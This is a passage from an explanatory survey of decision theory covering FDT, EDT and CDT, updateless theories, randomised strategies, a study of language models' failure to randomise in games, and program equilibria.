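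The relation FDT uses is narrower than the correlation EDT uses. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. On the usual analysis, EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. But a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so an agent following FDT thinks its risk of cancer is the same either way, and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before the prediction, but would never pay to bind itself not to smoke. They think an agent following a good theory should one-box and smoke without having to bind itself.

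### Two choices that define a theory

These theories depart from CDT in more than one way. MacDermott and colleagues separate the changes using a "mechanised causal graph". An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the agent's act, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows from causes to effects. The mechanised graph adds a node for the rule that produces the act. One arrow runs from this rule to the act, and another runs through the predictor's method to the prediction.

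CDT sets the act, which leaves the prediction fixed, while EDT treats the act as evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. A third possibility is to set the rule itself, which changes both the act and the prediction. With *U* for utility and "do" for setting something directly, the causal versions are:

CDT: expected *U* given do(act) and what the agent has observed

Updateless CDT: expected *U* given do(rule)

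The second formula evaluates a rule instead of an act and also drops the observations. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. An agent that evaluates rules but still takes into account that it sees a full box will take both transparent boxes, because no rule can now empty the full one. Choosing plans instead of acts therefore works only if the agent also ignores what it has seen when it compares the plans.

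A separate question is what depends on the act or rule. The answer can be evidential, causal or logical, where "logical" means that changing the output of a function changes it everywhere anything computes that function. Combining the two questions gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
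| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent boxes case, a theory's choice depends on whether it updates, regardless of its view of dependence. In the twin case, causal theories choose differently from the rest. Updateless CDT defects there because each twin runs its own compiled copy of the same source code, and altering one copy would not physically alter the other.

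Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three problems and needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only in problems such as the smoking lesion, and philosophers doubt whether those are well defined.

### Paying after tails

In the toxin puzzle, an agent that drinks at least has the million. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009), the agent is asked to pay without having gained anything. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would pay her $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the $100. The agent will never meet her again and is sure she is honest.

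If her predictions are right 99% of the time, the two plans had these values before the toss:

Pay after tails: 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900

Refuse after tails: 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

Planning to pay is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. Under either CDT or EDT, an agent that could bind itself to paying before the prediction would do so. But after tails, both theories recommend keeping the $100.

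Updateless decision theory and the updateless version of FDT recommend paying. So does cohesive decision theory, if the agent initially believed heads and tails were equally likely. A resolute agent pays only if it adopted the plan before the toss. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the agent should drink the toxin but should not pay here, because after tails it is $100 worse off than if it had never adopted the plan. An agent that applies this test avoids being made worse off by its own plan, but it can never convince the predictor that it will pay.

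The argument for paying is that, as MacDermott and colleagues note, an agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act can achieve the same results without a chance to precommit. Meacham adds an argument from self-recommendation, an idea of Brian Skyrms's. A decision theory recommends itself if it ranks its own followers' behaviour among the best ways of behaving. EDT fails this test with transparent boxes and CDT fails it with Satan's apple, even for agents whose desires are stable and who expect to follow the theory faithfully. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based CDT whose followers refuse to condition on certain observations, and argues that this refusal becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

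### Knowingly taking the worse option

These arguments show that it is good to be an agent that pays, but critics deny that this makes paying rational. According to *Can you control the past*, the most immediate objection is that such an agent picks a lower payoff even when it knows the payoffs for certain.

In William MacAskill's example Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she forecast that the agent, on seeing it, would take the right one. Otherwise she would have left both boxes empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is alone in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone later. FDT recommends taking the left box despite the bomb.

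Going left is the better plan on average. If the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, planning to go left even on seeing a bomb costs an average of a trillionth of a dollar, while planning to go right costs almost exactly $100. But by the time the agent has to choose, it can see the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* recasts such theories as being about commitment. This makes going left easier to accept as a commitment, but leaves open what an agent that made no commitment should do.

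Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises the same objection with a case where giving in costs only $1. A blackmailer who almost always predicts correctly who would pay will ruin the agent unless it pays, and nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then even as a plan made in advance, refusing is better only if fewer than about one in a million people who would refuse are blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

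Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT's followers do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over a whole life, those who refuse may do better because they face fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours. He thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how it performs across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this either.

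Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. A predictor may reward people for their predicted acts but not for the theory they follow. This reasonably excludes cases like the one in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, where an imagined government tortures believers in FDT. But Schwarz points out that a causalist will call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a closed box, which the agent can't control. So appeals to fairness can't settle the dispute unless the two sides agree on what an agent controls.

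Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a more explicit measure of success: how well people would do if a decision theory were enforced across a whole population, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is his new "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. The measure makes comparisons precise, but someone who shares Schwarz's view can still ask why success across a population should decide what one person ought to do.

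In another of Schwarz's cases, FDT doesn't seem to help its followers even on average. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. One commenter objected that a strict version is impossible, because the chain of ancestors would have to start somewhere. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be only probable evidence. The case also shows that FDT goes well beyond following one's own plan, since the son's existence depended on his father's decision.

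Schwarz suggests another way to get the practical benefits: changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. Barnett thinks they could matter more for artificial agents, which are more likely to have copies and to run on code that others can read.

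### Which moment, and whose plan

A theory that ranks plans in advance must specify how far in advance, because an unrelated earlier decision can otherwise change what it recommends. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT ranks plans from just before the agent's first decision, it ranks them on Thursday, when a plan can still influence the scan, and the agent takes one box. Without the peppermint, the first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, and the agent takes both boxes.

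Meacham avoids this by always going back to the agent's initial beliefs, but he finds it arbitrary to use the ones it happened to have. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal agent in its position. Even the beginning can be too late for a causal theory, as with the forecast from the agent's DNA.

The second difficulty is that different people may make the choices. For example, the buyer's wife might decide on Monday whether to pay for the opt-out. Her husband then makes only one decision, on Tuesday, after the seller's forecast. On the simplest reading of policy-CDT, he will buy a box and she will pay to prevent it, so the couple suffer a sure loss that one buyer making both decisions would have avoided. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear how policy-CDT should handle this.

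Meacham describes an extension that could. It ranks "global" strategies, which assign a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent then follows the strategy that the best one assigns to it. Judged from before the forecast, the couple's best strategy is for her not to pay and him not to buy. But the extension needs a single set of initial beliefs that everyone ought to share, and many philosophers doubt that there is one.

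### What depends on an algorithm's output

Functional decision theory makes the date of a decision less important, because a function's output for a given input does not happen on a particular day. But the theory needs an account of logical dependence, because the agent must consider what would follow if its function returned a different output, even though a different output is mathematically impossible.

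Schwarz sees several problems with supposing that FDT returns a different answer from the one it does. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, so the closed box would be empty and also contain a million. If the agent keeps some mathematical facts fixed to prevent this, its probabilities are no longer coherent, because those facts rule out the assumption. The agent must also decide whether changing FDT's answer to one problem changes its answers to others. Schwarz suggests that an agent could simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary possibility. He notes that FDT already resembles Gauthier's theory and one by Justin Fisher that evaluates dispositions.

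*Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses a sum from Yudkowsky and Soares to illustrate that FDT doesn't specify how to imagine a true sum being false. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, one could subtract the same numbers from both sides until 0 did not equal 0. Alternatively, addition might work normally except for this pair of numbers.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that every deterministic agent has a version of this problem. If its procedure is certain to return *b*, then asking what would happen if it returned *c* means considering something impossible. But CDT at least comes with a way to find the answer. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could randomly assign acts to similar agents and record the results, or assign them rules to test updateless CDT. Nobody knows what experiment, even in principle, would reveal what depends logically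 on what. Dai, in a comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, also finds it unclear what metaphysics makes sense of logical counterfactuals.

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to fill the gap by adding a step in which the agent, when it imagines an act, forgets whatever lies downstream of its choice. An agent that follows CDT doesn't need this step, because the effects of its act lie in the future. In a logical graph, however, an agent may already have observed something that depends on its choice. Parfit's traveller, for example, is already in the city, and "I am in the city" depends on "my algorithm pays". If rescue is worth 1,000 and the fare is 1, forgetting that she is in the city makes paying worth 999 and refusing worth 0, so she pays. If she doesn't forget, she keeps her money.

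The agent draws the graph by guessing intuitively which facts depend on which, then revising the guess until it matches the pattern of independence in its own probabilities. This fails for facts the agent already knows, because their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For those facts, the agent can try to return to an earlier state of ignorance, or it can count two facts as connected if the shortest arguments for them share steps. Readers noticed that the second method can't detect facts that count against each other, because a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

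The proposal also requires the agent never to update its probabilities on observations, because updating can lead to double counting, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder gives tails odds of 2 to 1 when she wakes. If she also treats her choice as determining the results of both awakenings after tails, she counts the extra awakening twice and bets at odds of 4 to 1. Refusing to update removes this error, but the agent must still update on arguments it works through in its head, and the post concedes that the line between those and the output of an external calculator is arbitrary.

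Even with these additions, the agent refuses to pay in some counterfactual muggings. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. The predictor's question has the same structure as before, but the digit doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the agent has no reason to forget it. The agent pays only if it also commits to ignoring some of what it has proved.

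## Randomised strategies

An updateless agent protects itself by predictably sticking to its policy, but an agent can also protect itself by being unpredictable. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer can toss a coin whose result the seller can't predict, then buy box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. This gives it at least an even chance of getting $3 for its dollar, so it gains 50 cents or more on average instead of losing 25. The buyer doesn't need a binding device or a new decision theory, but it must act on the result of the toss.

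### Why obey the coin?

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses a game from the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. In one version, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

If Row always played Top in the hope of $80, Column would always play Right and Row would get $10. Suppose instead that Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column then expects:

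Left: *p* × $10 + (1 − *p*) × $20 = $20 − $10*p*

Right: *p* × $20 + (1 − *p*) × $10 = $10 + $10*p*

These are equal when *p* is one half. Column then averages $15 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by learning Row's probabilities. By the same method, Column can protect itself by playing Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of $18.75 from either act. When both players mix this way, neither can do better by changing, so their strategies are in equilibrium. Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs. If the $80 prize rose to $800, Row should still play Top half the time, and only Column's probabilities would change.

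However, Row is now indifferent too. If its coin toss selects Bottom, Top has the same expected payoff, so Row has no reason to follow its plan. It also has no reason to deviate, so the plan is implementable by Schwarz's definition, but so is any other way of choosing, including ones that an opponent could predict. If Row comes to suspect that Column plays Left slightly more than one time in eight, it has a reason to play Top every time. A leader who has publicly committed to a mixture has an even stronger incentive to deviate, because the leader usually strictly prefers one of the acts once the follower has responded.

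Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT buyer never strictly prefers to use a coin. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of its acts, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. A buyer that breaks ties alphabetically therefore complies fully with CDT, and a seller who knows its habit can take its money. The coin also stops being attractive if the boxes differ at all. For example, if box 1 always contains an extra cent, a buyer that thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3 will buy box 1.

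Requiring ratifiable choices repairs this. As the buyer becomes surer that it will buy box 1, it also becomes surer that the seller foresaw this and left the $3 out of that box. If the seller predicts box 1 with the same probability that the buyer chooses it, the two boxes are equally good when that probability is about 0.502. This is the only mixture the buyer can be certain of using without wanting to change it. But the buyer is then indifferent between the boxes again, so the theory specifies which probabilities to use but provides no reason to obey the draw.

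### One toss or several

An agent with several choices to make can randomise once, by tossing a coin at the start to select a whole plan, or separately at each choice. Game theorists often reserve the term "mixed strategy" for the first method and call the second a "behavioural strategy".

In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets what it knew or did, can replace any mixture of whole plans with separate probabilities for each choice. Every outcome stays exactly as likely, whatever the other players do. Suppose an agent goes left or right, and after going left picks X or Y. At the start, it gives "left, then X" a probability of 1/2, and "left, then Y" and "right" 1/4 each. It can get the same result by going left with probability 3/4 and then picking X with probability 2/3, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The 2/3 is the probability of X given that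 the agent went left, so the agent has to remember going left to use it.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) gives an example of a player without perfect recall. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

If one coin toss could settle both choices, she would score half the time against any goalkeeper. With a separate toss for each, her choices match half the time and the goalkeeper dives the wrong way in half of those cases, so she scores a quarter of the time. Against a goalkeeper who dives each way equally often, she would do better to shoot left every time and score half the time. But a goalkeeper who foresaw this would always dive left. The game has an equilibrium if she can randomise over whole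 plans, but not if she must randomise at each choice point. Tewolde and colleagues rule out the single toss because carrying its result from one choice to the next would be a form of memory. They also prove that deciding whether a game of this kind has an equilibrium is computationally hard.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make randomising afresh at each decision better than any way of picking a whole plan at random at the start. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and never exiting is worth 1.

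A plan can't treat the exits differently, because he can't tell them apart. Without randomising, he can plan only to exit (worth 0) or to continue (worth 1), and a coin tossed at the start to choose between these plans can't get him more than 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his plan is worth:

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The best value of *p* is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3.

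A driver with no coin would be dynamically inconsistent under CDT, although nobody is predicting him. His best plan is to continue. When he reaches an exit, he knows that this plan takes him past both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting therefore seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. He has learned nothing new, since he always knew that he would come to an exit.

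With the mixed plan, the inconsistency disappears. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so three out of every five of his arrivals are at the first. His probability for being there is therefore 3/5. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, call this way of forming beliefs "generalised thirding", because it gives the thirder's answer in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A driver who follows CDT treats his choice as affecting only the exit he is at:

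Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The 2 is his expected payoff at the second exit if he follows his plan there (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2). The two acts are equally good, so he can keep to the plan.

Under EDT, a change of mind at one exit is evidence of the same change at the other. Suppose the driver considers continuing with probability *q* at both, but keeps his belief of 3/5 fixed. He calculates:

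3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × [4(1 − *q*) + *q*] = (8 + 6*q* − 9*q*²)/5

This is highest when *q* is 1/3, where it equals 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the original plan. So he wants to switch to a plan that was worth only 1 before he set out. If he then updates his belief to match the new plan and repeats the calculation until the plan stops changing, he settles on 4/9, which was worth about 1.19 before he set out. He gives extra weight to the longer journeys twice, the same double counting that made a thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem bet at odds of 4 to 1.

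A different rule for belief, "generalised double halving", removes the disagreement. It assigns probabilities to complete journeys and counts each journey once, however many exits it passes. Every journey passes at least one exit, so the driver learns nothing about which journey he is on by arriving at an exit. The value of switching to *q* is then 4*q* − 3*q*², as it was in advance, and 2/3 is best again. This rule doesn't suit CDT, though, because a CDT driver who used it would abandon the mixed plan and always continue. He would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, so continuing would seem to be worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

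### Plans that survive, good and bad

Tewolde and colleagues report that these pairings work in any one-player game with imperfect recall, including the driver's. The best advance plan is an equilibrium both for an EDT agent that uses halving and for a CDT agent that uses thirding. Each agent, on arriving at a choice point, finds that it can't improve on the plan.

Worse plans can also pass these tests. In one of their examples, an agent can press L, C or R, and may have to make this choice twice without knowing which time it is. Later, it may have to press X or Y. It gets 5 for pressing L, then R, then X, and 1 for pressing R and then immediately Y. Any other sequence earns nothing. The plan to press C earns nothing, but CDT accepts it because pressing L or R just once would not help. EDT rejects this plan, since pressing L half the time and R half the time, with X later, is worth 5/4. But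 EDT accepts the plan "R, then Y", which is worth only 1, because the agent would have to change its choices at both kinds of choice point to do better. CDT is more permissive than EDT, since it accepts every plan that EDT accepts and some that EDT rejects.

The guarantee for EDT also depends on Tewolde and colleagues' assumption that an agent's choice is evidence only about its choices at points it cannot distinguish from the present one. Beauty lost money in the white and black rooms because she took her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in another that looked different. Halving does not protect an agent that reasons this way from such losses.

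Finding the best advance plan can take an impractical amount of computation. CDT equilibria are easier to find, because they are exactly the plans where no small adjustment to the probabilities brings a proportional gain, so a program can search for them by gradual improvement. This matters for artificial agents, which may be unable to tell a test simulation from real use, or may be designed to delete private data. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 problems, many of them based on such situations. A commercial program that looks for the best plan failed on all but tiny ones. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, usually found CDT equilibria far faster than standard gradient methods. The plans it found were also worth at least as much.

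### Sellers who watch for the coin

Randomising protects the buyer in the Adversarial Offer only if the seller doesn't respond to the randomising itself. She can't foresee how a fair coin will land, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. She could therefore leave both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise.

No choice is then ratifiable. The buyer's other options were already unratifiable, and a buyer that is certain it will toss the coin expects both boxes to be empty and would rather keep its dollar. The seller's scheme is also unreliable, because it depends on the buyer believing that at least one box probably contains money. A buyer that thinks the seller expects it to randomise won't buy a box, so it won't lose any money.

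The seller can get round this by raising the prize. If the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, it must still give one of them at least a 10% chance of being full. With a prize of $11, that box seems worth at least $1.10. But the seller then profits only if the box the buyer takes is full less than one time in eleven, so she has to predict much more accurately than in the original offer.

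In a simpler scheme, the seller fills the boxes according to her forecast of the buyer's final choice, but empties them if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values buying at random at about −$1. The buyer therefore rules out randomising and is left with the original problem, in which CDT recommends buying a box at an average loss of 25 cents. A causalist could object that the buyer might randomise in its head, where the seller can't see. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why detecting this should be harder than predicting an ordinary choice. They add that if the buyer could always hide its randomising, one might as well say that Newcomb-like problems never arise.

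### When more control makes things worse

No complete plan was ratifiable in Newcomb Insurance, the case where an agent takes one box or both and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Schwarz adds a fair coin to this case. The agent can now let a toss decide how many boxes it takes. The predictor infallibly foresees whether the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land. The new plans have these average payoffs, shown with one of the old ones for comparison:

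| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

An agent that is certain it will toss the coin thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. "Toss, bet wrong" is then worth $75, and no other plan is worth more, so this plan is ratifiable. No other plan is ratifiable, so an agent that follows CDT and chooses a whole plan at the start must choose this one.

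If the agent instead makes its choices one at a time, then under best-equilibrium CDT it takes one box and bets on "right", as it did without the coin, and collects $125. It is dynamically inconsistent, because it doesn't carry out the plan it would have chosen at the start, and it is $50 better off as a result. Schwarz concludes that an agent able to bind its later choice shouldn't do so.

An agent that controls both choices at once can choose "toss, bet wrong", which pays the same $125 as "take one, bet right" if the closed box is full and $100 more if it is empty. But such an agent can't settle on taking one box, because it would see that taking both and betting on "wrong" pays more. Its control is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty. Permissive CDT would allow the agent to carry out the plan to toss the coin, so it can be consistent, but it then averages only $75. An agent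 that follows EDT takes one box, bets on "right" and gets $125 whether or not it controls both choices.

### Learning to mix

An agent can also arrive at its probabilities by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour. Many such programs are "value-based": they keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly pick the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), what happens when rewards depend on the probabilities with which the program acts as well as on the act itself. In their example, other drivers cut off a type of self-driving car more often if they know it is always cautious.

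Their main theorem is that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable plan, provided that it eventually picks the acts it rates highest and its estimates become accurate. If the learner settled on a plan under which some other act brought a higher reward, its estimates would come to reflect this, and it would move away from the plan.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills the closed box with the same probability that the program gives to one-boxing. A full box is worth 10, and taking the second box adds 5. If the program one-boxes with probability *p*, the acts and the plan are worth:

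One-boxing: 10*p*

Two-boxing: 10*p* + 5

The plan as a whole: 5 + 5*p*

The best plan is to one-box every time, which yields 10. But for any *p*, the program finds that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, so it can only settle on two-boxing every time, which yields 5. The theorem is less restrictive for a program that stops exploring. If the program never tries two-boxing, its estimate of that act's payoff can stay wrong, and it may keep one-boxing.

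A ratifiable plan always exists if rewards vary smoothly with the program's probabilities, but a learner may not reach it. When Death predicts which of two cities the program will choose, the only ratifiable plan, which is also the best plan, is to pick each city half the time. A common type of learner picks the act with the highest estimate except for occasional random trials. It never mixes evenly, so it never converges. Learners that vary their probabilities more gradually can reach an even mix in some games, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which these fail too, because the rewards push them away from the even mix whenever they get close.

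One response is to build a learner that evaluates whole plans rather than individual acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ranks its options by their worst-case expected value over a set of hypotheses. When an observation rules out part of the decision tree, the learner records what that part was worth, much as Machina recommended, so that its later evaluations agree with its original one. It chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far, the design handles only simple problems with finitely many outcomes, in which the situation stays the same from one choice to the next.

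### Language models that can't mix

Language models can fail to randomise when asked, even though they pick each word by a random draw. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" the rest of the time. When the stated probability was 49%, the answer was "0" almost every time. All eight models behaved in roughly this way, switching from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1" as the stated probability passed one half.

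Foster distinguished between a player's ability to choose suitable probabilities and its ability to act on them. He tested three downloadable models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), none of which is its developer's strongest commercial model. In one task, he gave the model two options and told it how likely it should be to choose each, testing nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. In the other, the model played Goeree and Holt's game as Row or Column, with a top prize of two, four or eight times the basic one, and had to work out its own strategy. Each decision took place in a new conversation. In some runs, the model could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

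The table shows results for models that reasoned before answering. The errors are average gaps, in percentage points, between how often the model chose an act and how often it should have. The opponent's gain is a percentage of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. Each pair gives the figure without the tool, then with it.

| Model | Error with stated probabilities | Error in the game | Used the tool in the game, at the two higher prizes | Opponent's gain |
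|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | 17.3, 2.2 | 99% | 25.8%, −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 19.5, 4.8 | 85% | 23.6%, 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 17.1, 12.0 | 62% | 15.9%, 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6, 0.9 | 18.5, 19.1 | 7% | 24.1%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4, 1.4 | 22.2, 8.5 | 62% | 21.5%, 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 25.2, 5.4 | 94% | 56.2%, 13.7% |

When the models were given probabilities and no tool, they behaved much as Yang and Zhang had found. Unless the two probabilities were equal, Haiku, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 always chose the likelier option, and the other two almost always did. The pattern was less uniform when the downloadable models answered without reasoning. Nemotron then chose the option named first in the instruction 56% of the time when that option's stated probability was 1%. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from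 9.1 points to 18.4.

Showing the models their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. When asked to choose each option half the time, five of the six got close to an even split over ten decisions, but they switched options 80 to 99% of the time, so an opponent could have predicted most of their choices from the previous one. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48.

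The random-number tool almost entirely fixed this part of the task. The models used it in nearly every decision, and their errors fell to about what a perfect randomiser would show in samples of this size. Yang and Zhang had suggested the failure might be a fundamental limitation of current models, although they also mentioned that models produced the right frequencies when asked to write code. Foster's results support the more hopeful view that models which can't randomise by themselves can still use a randomiser properly when told the probabilities.

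Choosing the probabilities was harder. Row should play Top half the time whatever its prize, but without the tool all six models played it at least 95% of the time when the prize was highest. Goeree and Holt's human subjects did so 96% of the time. The models sometimes did this even when they understood the game. Foster read a sample of their replies, and in all 16 from Gemma 4 the model had calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single act. In one, it observed that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and continued, "But since I have to pick one". Others chose the act with the larger equilibrium probability. In effect, these models faced the indifference problem and broke the tie in a way that an opponent could predict.

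Average frequencies can make predictable choices look random. With the lowest prize, Gemma 4 chose whichever act the instructions listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had listed each act first equally often, so Gemma 4 played Top exactly half the time as Row.

Models didn't always use the tool when it was available. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of its decisions when the prize was lowest, but in only 7% when it was higher, so its error in the game didn't fall. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time but chose the wrong probabilities. With the highest prize, it played Left as Column 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. In the version with an $80 prize, an opponent who knew this could play Top every time and average about $31 instead of $18.75.

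To estimate what an opponent could gain overall, Foster divided each model's replies to each prompt in half. He used one half to find the opponent's best act and the other to measure how well that act did. Without the tool, an opponent could gain between 16 and 56% of its equilibrium payoff against each of the six models. With the tool, it could still gain about 4 to 14% against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The estimated gains against Haiku and Luna could not be distinguished from zero, but Luna's estimate of 3.7% is almost the same as Qwen3.8's 3.9%. Luna's estimate is less certain mainly because Foster collected a quarter as many decisions from it, so his data don't show that Luna is safer.

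These figures assume an opponent who has seen the model respond to the same prompt, with the options in the same order, and who never has to adapt to a change in the model's behaviour. Such an opponent might not need much data, since Foster used only five replies per prompt to choose the opponent's act against the commercial models. What the opponent learns from one copy of a model can also help against other copies, since two copies of Qwen3.8 playing Row without the tool made the same choice 99% of the time. Foster suggests that anyone who knows the right probabilities should give them to the model along with the tool, since every model he tested could follow that instruction.

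## Agents that read or simulate one another, and races to commit first

Randomising protects an agent by hiding its next act, but an agent that wants others to cooperate often needs them to know in advance what it will do. A computer program that chooses the agent's act can serve as a precommitment if the other players can read it before they act and its owner can't change it. Unlike Ulysses' ropes, the program can also make the agent's act depend on what the other players have committed to.

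In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs an act. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Take a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*:

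| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player scores 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and score 0. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both comparisons succeed and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the comparison fails and the opponent's program defects. The player who switched gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, so neither player has a reason to switch. Each player would still gain 1 by defecting when the programs run, but can no longer do so.

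The arrangement fails if the texts differ at all. If one player types an extra space or renames a variable, both programs defect and the players get nothing, even if both wanted to cooperate. To avoid this, they need to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Programs that simulate or prove

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. The obvious method is to simulate the other program and copy its move, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and simulate its opponent the rest of the time. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so there are 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and each layer above copies it,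 so both players always get 2. A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.15.

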